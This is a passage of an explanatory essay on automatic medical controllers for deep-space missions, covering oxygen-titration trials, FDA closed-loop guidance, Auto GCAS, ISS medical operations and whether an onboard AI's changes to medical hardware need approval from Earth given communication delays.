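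The patient's blood oxygen has settled at 94 percent on four litres of oxygen a minute when the clip slides partly off her finger. The reading drops to 84, although her blood oxygen has not changed. The error is now 10, so the formula raises the flow to six litres. Because the reading stays at 84 whatever the flow, the running total grows by 10 every minute, and the formula adds another litre to the flow each time. Without a ceiling, the flow would reach 10 litres, the valve's maximum, after four minutes.

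She needs only four of those litres. The other six would waste 2,880 litres of oxygen over an eight-hour night, and most of it would end up in the cabin. If the ship's air system did not compensate, the oxygen concentration in a 50-cubic-metre cabin would rise from 21 percent to about 25 percent, increasing the risk of fire.

The limit on the rate of change barely helps here, since it allows a rise of 1.5 litres each minute and the fault builds up by only one. The five-litre ceiling does help, because it limits the waste to one litre a minute, or 480 litres over the night, and keeps the cabin below 22 percent even if nobody notices the false reading.

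The extra litre of oxygen should have raised the reading by about three points within several minutes, but the reading hasn't changed. The clip may be loose, but a patient with a collapsed lung might also respond poorly to more oxygen. Software with a single oximeter can't distinguish a loose clip from a patient in serious trouble, so it should sound an alarm when a low reading doesn't rise. A second oximeter on the earlobe would help distinguish the two. If the earlobe sensor reads 94 and the finger sensor reads 84, the controller should stop adding oxygen, return to the last flow at which the sensors agreed, and call someone to check.

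Putting the clip back may not correct the flow straight away. An hour of false readings would add 600 to the running total. The patient's true saturation on five litres is about 97 percent, so the total would then fall by only three a minute, and the flow would stay at its ceiling for more than three hours. Engineers call this windup and prevent it by freezing the total whenever the controller reaches a limit.

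A falsely high reading is more dangerous. After a cabin fire, a crew member may have carbon monoxide in her blood, which an ordinary pulse oximeter reads as oxygen. Her reading could look normal while she was suffocating, and the controller would reduce her oxygen. The floor would keep the flow from dropping below two litres, but she would need far more than that. Someone who knows about the smoke would have to override the controller.

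### What the regulators ask for

The main American guidance on such devices is the Food and Drug Administration's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023). Manufacturers may follow its recommendations or use other methods that satisfy the law.

Several of its recommendations apply to the slipped clip. The FDA suggests limits on the amount delivered, the total over time and the rate of change. It also recommends that the device warn its user when delivery has stayed at the maximum for longer than expected without reaching the target. It cautions that a sensor accurate enough for use on its own may not be accurate enough for a control loop. A simple controller acts on every reading it receives, including strange ones that a nurse could reject. Pulse oximeters can also lose accuracy at low saturations, where the controller makes its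 largest adjustments.

In the FDA's example of a fallback, a machine delivering a drug continues at a preset rate and notifies the user if a sensor comes loose. The display should show why the mode changed, how much drug the patient has received and how to fix the problem. Manufacturers should consider how long the user needs to respond, and the fallback must not get in the way of a person who wants to take over. On a small ship, where the only carer may be asleep, the fallback would have to be safe for most of a night.

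The FDA also warns that successful control can hide a worsening illness. In the oxygen case, the patient's infection could spread for two days while the controller raised her flow from two litres to almost five. Her saturation would stay at 94 percent, so the low-oxygen alarm would never sound. Her rising flow would reveal the decline, so the device should display the flow history and sound an alarm when the flow climbs. *Oxygen Saturation Targeting in the Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, a 2025 review of newborn care, raises the same concern about automatic oxygen control.

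Two control loops acting on one patient, such as one for blood pressure and another for anaesthesia, can interfere with each other, and the FDA asks manufacturers to study the interaction. A spacecraft's life-support system adds a loop that hospitals don't have. When oxygen leaks from the mask into the cabin, the life-support system detects it and reduces its own supply. This keeps the cabin air normal and the fire risk low, but it also hides the waste if the mask controller is using too much oxygen, unless someone compares the mask's oxygen flow with the life-support system's.

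The guidance also lists human problems: automation bias, less vigilant monitoring, and loss of skill when the machine makes every decision. Loss of skill is serious for a medical officer who may go a year without treating a patient and will then take over only when the controller has failed. She would need to practise with the controller turned off.

The FDA recommends that manufacturers follow IEC 60601-1-10, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, or an equivalent method. The standard, IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), was first published in 2007 and has since been amended. It sets requirements for alarms, fallback modes, logging the controller's variables, and managing disturbances, which are outside influences such as a second drug or a change of posture. The FDA also recommends logging every change of mode and every human intervention so that investigators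 can find the cause of an injury.

ANSI, the American standards body that sells the standard, says it covers adaptive controllers and neural networks as well as simple formulas. IEC acknowledges in the introduction that classical software validation can be insufficient to keep risks acceptable in all clinical conditions. The FDA makes no specific recommendations about machine learning and invites manufacturers to discuss it with the agency. The standard therefore covers a controller that learned its control law from data, but such a controller would be harder to assure and has less detailed guidance behind it.

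### Trials of automatic oxygen

According to *Oxygen Saturation Targeting in the Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, studies have found that hospital staff keep newborns in intensive care within their target oxygen range only 16 to 64 percent of the time. The review also describes a pooled analysis of 13 trials with 343 patients, in which automatic control did better than manual control.

Adults seem to benefit as well. HealthDay's *Autonomous Oxygen Titration Increases Proportion of Time in Normoxemia* (August 2026) describes a randomised trial by David Douin of the University of Colorado and colleagues in patients hospitalised with injuries, burns, acute breathing illness or conditions that needed urgent surgery. Over 72 hours, patients on automatic oxygen spent substantially more time at normal oxygen levels, and less time at low levels, than those under usual care.

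The table compares three other trials, with the automatic result first in each pair. The trauma results come from *Automated control of inspired oxygen* (2026). *AI-Driven and Automated Systems for Continuous Oxygen Saturation Monitoring*, a 2026 review, summarises the findings of Hansen and colleagues, who studied people in hospital with a flare-up of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. The figures for preterm babies come from *Closed-Loop Automated Oxygen Control in Preterm Infants Receiving Non-Invasive Respiratory Support*, a 2025 review.

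| Patients | Time in target range | Low oxygen | Work for staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 195 adults on ventilators after trauma or urgent surgery | 30.1% against 36.8% (medians) | 22% against 38% of patients fell below 88% saturation | Fewer manual adjustments |
| 19 adults in hospital with COPD | 85.1% against 46.6% | Significantly less time | Much less manual intervention |
| Extremely low birth weight babies, over 12 hours | 58% against 33% | 14% against 11% of the time below 85% saturation | No figure |

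The trauma trial is the largest of the three and has the least favorable result, because automatic control kept patients in range for less of the time. The shortfall was within the limit the researchers had set beforehand, so they called automatic control "noninferior", a weaker claim than "equal". The target range was narrow, from 92 to 96 percent. A patient whose lungs are recovering can reach 97 or 98 percent on ordinary air, and no controller can lower that figure, which may account for some of the time out of range.

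Far fewer patients on automatic control dropped below 88 percent, which is the more dangerous way to miss the target. This is probably the most useful result in the table for a carer working alone who needs to sleep.

The babies had the opposite trade-off. Automatic control cut the time they spent with too much oxygen from 54.8 to 26.5 percent, but slightly increased their time with oxygen saturation below 85 percent. Long episodes of low oxygen and the deepest drops became rarer. Another study in the same review found that the controller gave more oxygen on average than staff did, and the researchers suspected that it reacted too strongly and overshot. Someone has to decide whether too much or too little oxygen is worse before choosing the controller's target and constants, and the answer may be different for a ship with a finite tank and a sealed cabin than for a hospital.

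### Ventilators and drugs

Better readings don't guarantee that patients recover sooner. *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026), the largest trial to test this, compared 602 patients on a ventilator that adjusted itself with 599 whose staff followed a fixed protocol, in seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland. In the first 28 days, patients spent a median of 16.7 days alive and off the ventilator with automatic control and 16.3 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Deaths were also similar. Severe shortage of oxygen and severe build-up of carbon dioxide were less common with automatic control, but those differences were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

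This seems to conflict with a pooled analysis of 62 trials and about 5,000 patients, summarised by NEJM Journal Watch, in which automation shortened ventilation by an average of 1.7 days. That analysis covered only weaning, the gradual withdrawal of the ventilator, and compared automated weaning with usual care, in which staff follow protocols unevenly. Automation has less room to improve on staff who follow a good protocol closely, as they probably did in the newer trial.

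A spacecraft has no intensive care team. If a controller can match trained nurses and physicians, it will probably do better than one tired medical officer, so the finding of "no difference" in a Dutch hospital supports automatic control. But the hospital patients also had those nurses and physicians standing by. The trials measured automatic control with expert supervision, and their results don't show how well it would work without that supervision.

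Drugs are harder to control than oxygen because their effects start later and last longer. Insulin lowers blood sugar for hours after a dose, so a controller that used only the current level would keep adding insulin while earlier doses were still working, and the patient's blood sugar could fall dangerously low. The FDA therefore suggests a limit that accounts for any delivered drug that has not yet taken effect. *Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems*, a 2022 review, reports that the agency has approved a semi-automated "artificial pancreas". Wearers of such systems typically still have to enter their meals into the pump.

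In anaesthesia, a controller can adjust a drug according to electrical signals from the brain. The FDA points out that surgical instruments disturb those signals, and that anaesthetics also lower blood pressure, a drop that a controller monitoring only the brain would not detect. Designers may need separate control laws for inducing anaesthesia, maintaining it and waking the patient, with safe transitions between them. These problems make anaesthesia a poor first candidate for unattended control, even though few crews would include an anaesthetist.

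### Battlefields and other remote places

Medical care in spaceflight is closer to military medicine than to hospital care. *Bridging the gap between military prolonged field care monitoring and exploration spaceflight* (Schlotman, Lehnhardt and colleagues, 2019) compares a crew medical officer with a combat medic caring for a badly wounded soldier when evacuation is delayed. Neither is necessarily a physician, and both have limited supplies and may be unable to reach expert help.

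Oxygen is heavy to carry on combat transport, and the armed forces have long hoped that automation would waste less of it. With that aim, Johannigman, Branson and colleagues (2009), in *Autonomous Control of Inspired Oxygen Concentration during Mechanical Ventilation*, tested an automatic controller on injured patients, with four-hour periods of automatic and ordinary care in random order. The 2026 trauma trial appears to continue this work. A closely matching registry entry, *FiO2 Closed Loop Control Ventilation* on Decentrialz, lists Zoll, a medical device manufacturer, as sponsor and the US Air Force as collaborator. According to Veeva, another registry site, the controller uses a version of the formula above with an added term for how quickly the error is changing, and its designers meant it to respond within seconds when saturation falls below 88 percent.

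Patients on automatic control used less oxygen in the trauma trial but more in another trial. *Products, Performance, and Technological Development of Ambulatory Oxygen Therapy Devices*, a 2026 review, describes 31 people with COPD who carried out everyday activities with a portable controller and an oxygen cylinder on a wheeled walker. The device delivered up to eight litres a minute and adjusted the flow every second, based on the average reading from the previous 15 seconds. Compared with each patient's fixed prescription, it tripled the flow, and the patients finished faster, were less breathless and had fewer severe drops in saturation.

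Both results make sense because staff tend to give ventilated patients more oxygen than they need, to be safe, while a fixed prescription can be too low for someone who gets up and walks. Whether a controller saves oxygen depends on which of these errors it corrects. A mission planner therefore can't assume that automation will make the oxygen supply last longer, and should add a limit on total use, which would need the commander's agreement.

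A controller is also limited by what it measures. A bleeding person's body narrows blood vessels and speeds up the heart to protect the brain, so ordinary vital signs can look acceptable until shortly before collapse. Schlotman and colleagues describe a monitor that estimates how much of this capacity to compensate remains. It compares the shape of the pulse wave with waves recorded from about 200 volunteers while suction on the lower body imitated blood loss. In an experiment with real bleeding, two volunteers' vital signs had barely changed, but one had used about 70 percent of this capacity after losing 1,200 millilitres of blood, while the other had used only 30 percent after losing 1,400.

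A pump that delivered fluid according to blood pressure alone would have treated these two people the same way, and treated both late. The monitor might make a better sensor for such a pump, but the work with volunteers did not test the two together. However, Schlotman and colleagues report that emergency teams and combat medics who had the monitor's display acted over 40 percent sooner on average.

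### A fighter aircraft that pulls up by itself

In aviation, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has saved lives by taking control from the pilot in an emergency. It flies on American F-16 fighters and, since 2019, on the F-35. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the software combines the aircraft's position and performance with a digital terrain map to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, the system rolls the wings level at the last instant and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It works even if the pilot is distracted or unconscious, and a pilot who is awake can override it.

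Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, describes a trainee who blacked out under high acceleration in an F-16 and survived because the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft up. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The laboratory, which developed Auto GCAS with Lockheed Martin and NASA, estimates that it can prevent 98 percent of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths and 26 percent of aircraft losses to such crashes.

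The system is acceptable in large part because it manoeuvres so late. Air Combat Command, the Air Force command responsible for fighters, requires that it activate only when a collision would otherwise occur. By then a conscious pilot has had every chance to act, so the system seldom overrules a sensible decision. A medical equivalent would be a pump that stopped an opioid when the patient's breathing slowed to a rate no physician would accept, and left all less severe cases to the crew.

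The comparison is weaker for continuous control. Auto GCAS acts for a few seconds and then returns control to the pilot, whereas an oxygen controller might run for two weeks, during which the crew's skills may fade. Terrain also stays as mapped, while a patient's condition changes and a finger clip can slip. Even so, Auto GCAS is a counterexample to the general claim that a person must approve every life-or-death action, because the unconscious trainee could not have approved the recovery and would have died if the system had required confirmation.

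### Whether results on Earth carry over to weightlessness

Almost all this evidence comes from people on Earth, and a crew member's body changes in flight. Schlotman and colleagues mention fluid shifts, dehydration, and bone and muscle loss, and report that aerobic capacity can fall by up to about 17 percent early in a stay on the space station. A dose that suits a patient on Earth might therefore be wrong for a crew member in flight. Nobody appears to have published a trial of a closed-loop controller treating a patient in weightlessness.

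Feedback answers part of the objection, because the controller adjusts to the patient's actual response and doesn't need to predict it exactly. In the oxygen example, each extra litre a minute raised saturation by three points. If the patient responded twice as strongly, the same formula would settle at three litres a minute instead of four. If she responded half as strongly, she would need six litres, so the flow would rise only to the ceiling of five, leaving her saturation at 92.5 percent, and an alarm would call for help. The flow would swing up and down without settling only if her response were more than six times as strong as expected.

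A delay causes more trouble than a difference in strength. If each reading reached the controller five minutes late, those same settings would make the flow swing further each time, because the controller would keep correcting a shortage that it had already corrected. Poor circulation in the fingers can delay an oximeter's reading, so engineers would need to measure that delay in flight. (A controller on Earth would do worse still, since even the shortest round trip for a signal to Mars takes longer than that.)

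Feedback also can't make up for hardware that behaves differently in weightlessness. Bubbles in a drip no longer float to the top, so an infusion pump could push air into a vein even if its software calculated the correct dose. Only testing the pump in weightlessness would show whether this happens.

Engineers can simulate the patient's side of the control loop. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* describes how they build a mathematical model of the body, vary its parameters widely to create many synthetic patients, and test the controller on each one. *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* adds that the evidence must cover changes within one patient as well as differences between patients. A space programme could include synthetic crew members with less blood plasma and weaker hearts. But a model contains only the physiology its makers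 thought to include, and very few people have been seriously ill in space, so there is little data to check it against.

A cautious programme would therefore start with narrow limits. For the first day of treatment, the controller might only recommend a flow, while the medical officer set the valve and compared the patient's response with the prediction. She could then let the controller adjust the flow by half a litre either way, and later by more. Each time she widened the limits, she would have to judge how far this patient differs from the ones in the trials, which is hard for anyone who isn't a physician.

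## The case for approval from Earth

Today, a medical officer who couldn't judge whether a controller's limits suited her patient would ask a physician in Houston. Supporters of approval from Earth want to keep that arrangement for as long as distance allows. Under their plan, an onboard AI could propose a change to medical hardware, but someone on the ground would have to approve it before it took effect.

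The main argument for approval from Earth is that a crew can't have enough expertise on board. Researchers have identified more than 100 medical conditions relevant to spaceflight. *The value of a spaceflight clinical decision support system* (Russell, Burian and colleagues, 2023) argues that even two or three physicians aboard would not have broad enough expertise for a mission of several years. In the oxygen case, a lung specialist on the ground could read the patient's scans while an engineer calculated what four litres a minute would do to the cabin air. The ground team would have her full medical records and could rehearse a difficult procedure on a simulator before the medical officer tried it on her. *Supporting Crew Autonomy in Deep Space Exploration* (Wu and Vera, 2019), a report on a NASA meeting about how crews might cope alone, describes mission control as a safety net for this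 reason.

People on the ground are also in better condition to think. Russell and colleagues list noise, pain, disrupted sleep, confinement and raised carbon dioxide among the things that affect an astronaut's thinking. A fault in the cabin air could therefore impair the medical officer's judgement just when she has to decide about a patient's oxygen. The flight surgeon breathes ordinary air and can rest at home between shifts. A defender of crew authority would answer that the flight surgeon also has less at stake. The crew's greater stake is a good reason to let them choose which risks to take, but it doesn't make their calculations more reliable when they are tired.

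### Medical practice on the space station

Every mission to the International Space Station has its own flight surgeon, who talks privately with each crew member once a week and can reach the crew directly at other times. A biomedical engineer sits beside the flight surgeon in mission control, monitors data on the cabin environment, distributes the crew's physiological data and schedules medical activities. Levin, Steller and colleagues (2023) add in *Enabling Human Space Exploration Missions Through Progressively Earth Independent Medical Operations (EIMO)* that the flight surgeon and a deputy are on call day and night and can bring in specialists from any branch of medicine within minutes.

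The station always has a crew medical officer aboard. If an astronaut is a physician, they take the role. More often it goes to someone with about 40 hours of medical training, according to Russell and colleagues. That is enough only because people on Earth interpret the data and guide the procedures. The station's medical kit can also be modest, because it has to support a seriously ill astronaut only until a docked capsule can take the crew back to Earth, which Levin and colleagues put at less than 24 hours.

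Approval from Earth would change little on the space station, because people on the ground already make most medical decisions. But the present system depends on astronauts asking for advice and following it. If a pump could not run until Houston sent a code, a broken communications link could stop a treatment that everybody aboard wanted.

### A blood clot treated from the ground

The best-documented treatment directed from Earth began with a research scan. Auñón-Chancellor and colleagues described the case in 2020 in *Venous Thrombosis during Spaceflight*, a report in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. About two months into a six-month stay on the station, an astronaut who felt nothing unusual had an ultrasound for a study of blood vessels. The scan suggested a clot in the left internal jugular vein, which drains blood from the head.

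NASA's doctors consulted a clotting specialist from outside the agency. A blood thinner would help stop the clot from growing, but it would also make any injury bleed more, far from a hospital. The doctors decided to treat the clot. The station had a limited supply of enoxaparin, an injected blood thinner, so they set doses to make it last until a cargo ship brought apixaban tablets about six weeks later. Radiologists on Earth guided the astronaut through follow-up scans. The astronaut stopped the tablets four days before the journey home, and the clot needed no further treatment after landing.

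This case favours the ground team on almost every point. A medical officer with 40 hours of training could not have weighed a silent clot against the danger of bleeding, and the decision was not urgent. A delay of 20 minutes each way would have made live guidance of the scans impractical but would hardly have affected the choice of drug. On the way to Mars, though, no cargo ship could bring the tablets. Doctors on Earth could still decide on treatment, but they would have to choose from the drugs on board.

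### The early return of Crew-11

On 7 January 2026, the evening before a planned spacewalk, the astronaut Mike Fincke was having dinner on the station when he found he couldn't speak. He felt no pain, and the episode passed after about 20 minutes. His crewmates saw he was in distress and called the flight surgeons (CBS News, *Astronaut Mike Fincke leaving NASA months after medical emergency in space*). In a statement NASA (2026) released for him, Fincke credited his crewmates' quick response and the flight surgeons' guidance with stabilising him.

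The crew also examined him with the station's ultrasound machine. No physician was aboard, but NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, doubted that one would have changed the outcome, according to CNN's *An astronaut suddenly couldn’t speak in space*.

Isaacman decided to bring all four members of Crew-11 home early after talking to NASA's chief medical officer, James Polk, and other leaders. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA DECIDES TO BRING CREW-11 HOME EARLY, BUT NOT AN EMERGENCY* (2026) reports that NASA called this a "controlled medical evacuation", as distinct from an emergency return, which takes hours. DW quoted Polk as citing a "lingering risk" and an open question about the diagnosis. The capsule landed on 15 January, eight days after the episode, and Fincke went to a hospital in California. The station lacked the advanced imaging that his doctors wanted. SpacePolicyOnline's *Mike Fincke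 Shares More About His Medical Event* (2026) says that the doctors still didn't know the cause after numerous tests. Neither Fincke nor NASA has published a diagnosis.

People on Earth advised the crew during the episode, decided to bring Crew-11 home, and provided hospital care afterwards. No crew should have had to make the decision to return, which cancelled two spacewalks and left three people on the station, only one of them American. Isaacman could weigh the effects on the whole programme against Fincke's health. The crew would have found it hard to judge impartially, because they included Fincke himself and friends of his who would lose a month in space.

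Near Mars, very little of this help would have arrived in time. With signals taking ten minutes each way, the first reply would have reached the crew at about the time Fincke began to speak again. The nearest hospital scanner would have been months away. Some of the gap is due to equipment, since Fincke told Central Florida Public Media that NASA had not updated some of the station's medical equipment since the early 2010s (*Astronaut Mike Fincke retires. Space healthcare readies for next big mission*, 2026). Better machines aboard would let a crew collect more evidence for the doctors at home, but the crew would also have more to interpret while they waited for a reply.

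### Remote control under the human-rating rules

Requirement 5.3.3 in Bayt protects the ground's ability to operate a spacecraft, under the same three conditions as the crew's. If the oxygen patient's only carer also fell ill, a flight surgeon on Earth might save the patient's life by raising the flow remotely, which would meet the condition about catastrophes. Bayt requires only enough contact with Earth to satisfy the three conditions, not constant contact.

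Remote control also brings another source of mistakes. Bayt counts people in mission control as operators, so the rule that one accidental action must not cause a catastrophe covers a flight surgeon who types 40 litres instead of four. A correct command can also do harm if it arrives late. Suppose signals take ten minutes each way and the patient's reading is 88 percent at noon. The flight surgeon sees it at 12:10, thinks for five minutes and sends a command to double the flow, which reaches the ship at 12:25. But the medical officer warmed the patient's hand at 12:05 and the reading rose to 95 percent, so the command would double the oxygen for a patient who doesn't need more.

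The flight surgeon could prevent this by attaching conditions. The ship's computer would raise the flow only if the reading was still below 90 percent and nobody aboard had touched the valve since noon. Her approval would then be a small standing authorisation, and the computer would determine whether its conditions were met.

Under Requirement 5.2.10, functions that keep the crew alive must work without relying on Earth, which limits when designers can require approval from the ground. If the requirement covers a portable oxygen supply, a mask that needed Houston's approval to deliver more oxygen would probably violate it whenever the patient's life depended on the increase. Designers could still let people on Earth veto or reverse a change, as long as the equipment worked when no message came.

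Bayt allows an exception for hazards that take a long time to do harm when a return vehicle is present, because the crew can go home before the harm occurs. Slowly failing equipment near the Moon might qualify. The exception would rarely apply to a crew halfway to Mars, since few medical problems would take longer than the rest of the trip to do harm.

### Experiments with delayed messages

Researchers have tested, mostly on the ground, how people work when messages arrive late. Frank (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, summarises tests in NASA's Deep Space Habitat, a mock-up of a spacecraft's living quarters. Crews and flight controllers worked through routine activities, equipment failures and medical emergencies with delays of 1.2 to 5 seconds for the Moon, 50 seconds for a near-Earth asteroid and 300 seconds for Mars. They tried each scenario with present-day space station methods,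 and again with AI-based planning and fault-management tools, better displays and new rules for communicating.

Mental workload generally increased with the delay for both the crew and the controllers. The tools reduced it for both groups and made coordination easier. The software, displays and communication rules were introduced together, so the comparison can't show how much of the benefit came from the AI. Frank doesn't give the number of participants, and his summary covers workload and coordination but not whether a simulated patient in the medical emergencies did any better.

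In *Impact of communication delays to and from the International Space Station*, Kintz and colleagues (2016) had three astronauts and 18 people in mission support carry out tasks with and without a one-way delay of 50 seconds during a 166-day mission. Participants rated their performance and mood after each task. With the delay, they reported lower well-being, poorer communication and more stress and frustration. In interviews, the astronauts said they had the most trouble with tasks that required a lot of communication with the ground or left the crew little freedom to proceed alone. A medical procedure guided from Earth has both features.

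The study is valuable because its setting was real, but it included only three astronauts and relied on their own ratings. The delay was also short compared with that of a signal from Mars at its farthest, which takes more than 26 times as long.

Longer delays may not be proportionately worse. Love and Reagan (2013), in *Delayed voice communication*, compared delays of 50 and 300 seconds in simulated missions and were surprised to find the shorter delay just as hard to work with. People lost track of which messages the other side had heard, and sometimes talked over an incoming call. Sending fewer, longer messages and keeping careful records of the time helped. Text messages left a useful record but were hard to use for people with busy hands, which would include a medical officer holding a mask to a patient's face.

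This seems to disagree with the Deep Space Habitat tests, in which workload rose with delay. A likely explanation is that the biggest change comes when the delay makes conversation impossible, and fifty seconds is already long enough to do that. A request for approval then has to contain everything the flight surgeon might want to know, including the patient's temperature and the state of the clip on her finger, because each forgotten detail requires another exchange.

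Later simulations have used communication delays closer to those of a real Mars voyage. In NASA's CHAPEA programme, four volunteers spent 378 days in a mock Mars habitat in Houston, from June 2023 to July 2024, with delays of up to 22 minutes each way. NASA designed the stay to study health and performance under many Mars-like restrictions, such as limited food and isolation, so the effect of the delay alone is hard to isolate.

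Frank reports an encouraging result from a seven-month trial in which station crews managed a water-quality analyser and a set of laptops, which ground teams normally do. The crews used software that watched for faults, helped to plan activities and gave them diagrams and data that crews don't usually have. They used it 22 times. The crew and software together succeeded 88 percent of the time on the analyser, the only one of the two systems with a reliable record of the right answers.

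An 88 percent success rate is respectable for a water analyser but would be alarming for an infusion pump. The trial shows that a crew with good software can take over some of the ground team's work. However, none of these experiments had people on Earth approve an AI's changes to medical hardware, so the drawbacks of waiting for approval can still only be inferred from other kinds of task.

### Earth-independent medical operations

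NASA accepts that much of its medical work will have to move aboard the spacecraft. In June 2022, 30 experts affiliated with the agency met for two days to define Earth-independent medical operations, and Levin and colleagues published the result. They describe "medical primacy" shifting gradually from Earth to space as missions go farther. The table lists their reasons.

| | Space station | Moon | Mars |
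|---|---|---|---|
| Time to bring a patient home | Less than 24 hours | Up to 2 weeks | As long as the mission itself |
| New supplies | On fairly short notice | Far less often | Almost none |
| Help from Earth in a crisis | Live guidance, step by step | Advice on urgent decisions, but guiding a procedure is harder | Advice after the crew has stabilised the patient |

Teams on Earth keep the work they can do before launch, such as screening astronauts, planning and training, and they continue to offer specialist advice and track illnesses and supplies. The crew take over treatment, unexpected illness and everything that happens while the link is down. Levin and colleagues add that deep-space links carry little data, besides delaying messages, which supporters of approval from Earth tend to overlook. A detailed scan or a video may take too long to send to be medically useful, so even a patient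 who could safely wait for a specialist might need a good diagnosis aboard.

NASA's rules have moved in the same direction. A 2014 version of its crew health standard sorted missions into levels of care, mostly by length. The top level, for lunar and planetary missions of more than 210 days, called for carers trained to the standard of a physician and for a policy on ending treatment that was hopeless or that endangered healthy crew members. Levin and colleagues object that this grouped the Moon with Mars, although a patient can return from the Moon within weeks. In 2022 NASA replaced the levels with a calculation for each mission. Software simulates thousands of voyages, using estimates of how often each illness occurs and what happens with and without treatment, then selects the equipment and drugs that reduce risk the most for their weight and volume.

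Levin and colleagues leave "primacy" vague. They don't say whose decision would stand if a medical officer near Mars wanted to double a patient's oxygen and the flight surgeon on Earth disagreed 20 minutes later.

### Estimating the value of software advice

Software might supply medical expertise when Earth can't do so quickly. Russell and colleagues tried to estimate how much that would help. They graded medical skill on a scale of 0 (no training), 1 (basic emergency technician), 2 (paramedic), 3 (emergency nurse), 4 (new medical graduate) and 5 (experienced physician), and rated problem-solving and manual skill separately. They then simulated a 26-month mission with different levels of crew skill.

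With problem-solving and manual skill both at level 1, roughly that of a station medical officer, the simulation produced up to three deaths. Raising both to level 5 reduced deaths by at least 34 percent, so three would become about two. Problem-solving mattered more than manual skill, and the crew needed more than level 3 before the risk fell substantially.

The analysis estimates the value of having a physician's skill aboard, but Russell and colleagues assume rather than show that software gives an emergency technician that skill. They call the results preliminary and say that other experts have yet to review whether the method is clinically and operationally valid. The finding about problem-solving is still useful to both sides. Houston supplies diagnosis and judgement today, so the simulation helps explain why the station can manage with so little training aboard, and why a crew that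 loses quick contact with Earth would miss that help so much.

Russell and colleagues also describe a hypothetical case in which exercise equipment strikes a crew member on the chest. The software rates a bruise as most likely but requests a heart tracing and a blood test to rule out something worse. Half an hour later the patient is short of breath, and her oxygen saturation has fallen. The software recommends extra oxygen and guides the medical officer through an ultrasound scan, which suggests a collapsed lung. It then instructs him to wait for mission control and to practise inserting a needle into the chest in the meantime. A cardiologist on Earth reviews the heart tracing. After the second alert, a trauma team there studies the scans and recommends pure oxygen for 48 hours.

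Without the software, the medical officer searches for a protocol, sends a message that lacks the test results, and waits between 45 minutes and several hours for an answer. Russell and colleagues wrote both versions of the scenario, so the comparison illustrates their case but isn't evidence for it. It shows a sensible division of authority. The software turns up the lights, prioritises messages and suspends the patient's duties by itself, but only recommends treatment. The crew give the first oxygen without asking anyone, and the team on Earth decides about the next two days.

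### Decisions that can wait

Wu and Vera's meeting considered two kinds of problem comparatively easy. In an emergency the crew follow a practised response, and with a slow problem they can safely wait for the ground. The meeting concentrated on the cases in between, where something critical has a fault and nobody can yet predict the consequences. The participants thought the software of the time could handle only problems that resembled earlier ones. Language models have improved greatly since 2019, but a crew with an unfamiliar fault would still want help from engineers and doctors on the ground if there was time to ask.

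The medical hardware decisions best suited to Earth are those that set the terms of a treatment. A flight surgeon can choose the target for an oxygen controller, widen its limits after the first uneventful day, or select a drug for a clot that isn't causing symptoms. She can also review proposed changes to the onboard AI's software, which should rarely be urgent. Ending a hopeless treatment is another decision suited to Earth. It is irreversible and the crew are the patient's friends, so they should at least hear from someone outside the ship before deciding.

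Waiting is safe only if the patient is stable under an interim treatment the crew can start themselves. A blocked airway or an overdose in progress rules out waiting.

The chest injury involves both kinds of decision. A breathless patient needs oxygen at once, and no one should wait for Earth to approve it. Continuing the oxygen for forty-eight hours should require approval. A mask that delivers nearly pure oxygen typically needs at least ten litres a minute, which comes to 28,800 litres over that period, or what five adults consume in nine or ten days. Engineers on Earth could calculate the effect on the oxygen supply and the risk of fire during the first few hours of treatment. The request would need a deadline, however, because the link might fail or the Sun might block it. If no answer came within, say, six hours, the medical officer and the commander would decide.

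## Whether a person can decide in time when links are slow or lost

Whether a decision can wait for an answer from Earth, or even from the next module, comes down to a sum. A person can supervise a change to medical hardware only if

detection + message travel + decision + action < time to effect

Timing starts when the fault or illness begins, which may be well before an alarm sounds. Message travel time includes one round trip, plus another for each extra question. Decision time includes the time a person needs to wake up and find the right screen. Action time lasts until the treatment starts to work, so for a tablet it includes the time the body takes to absorb the drug.

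Engineers already use versions of this test. Badger and colleagues (2018), in *Spacecraft Dormancy Autonomy Analysis for a Crewed Martian Mission*, define "time to criticality" as how long a problem takes, after its first sign, to critically affect operations if no human responds. That is roughly the time to effect minus the time to detect the problem. They studied an empty ship orbiting Mars while its crew worked on the surface. Earth would lose contact with the ship for about an hour in each two-hour orbit, and for two to three weeks at solar conjunction, when only the crew on the surface could help. Badger and colleagues therefore wanted every subsystem to last several hours or more without a human response.

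NASA's *SWE-134* likewise requires safety-critical and mission-critical software that detects a fault to make the system safe before the hazard would otherwise occur.

### Three cases and three supervisors

The times in this comparison are illustrative and do not come from a medical study. A flight surgeon would replace them with estimates for a particular patient. The supervisor is beside the patient, in another part of the habitat, or on Earth, where signals take ten minutes each way.

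In the first case, the valve that feeds a patient's oxygen mask sticks shut, and the onboard AI requests approval to switch her to a reserve tank. Without the switch, she will come to harm in ten minutes. Detecting the fault takes one minute, and the switch takes another minute to take effect. Someone at the bedside needs one minute to decide, a flight surgeon awake at a console needs two, and a medical officer asleep in another module needs four.

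The second patient has severe flank pain. The AI suspects a kidney stone and proposes an infusion of fluid and a painkiller. Serious harm is 12 hours away. The examination and scan take an hour, and setting up the pump and easing the pain take 30 minutes. The decision takes 30 minutes if made at the bedside, 45 minutes if made elsewhere in the habitat, and an hour if made on Earth, where a specialist asks another question, which requires a second round trip of messages.

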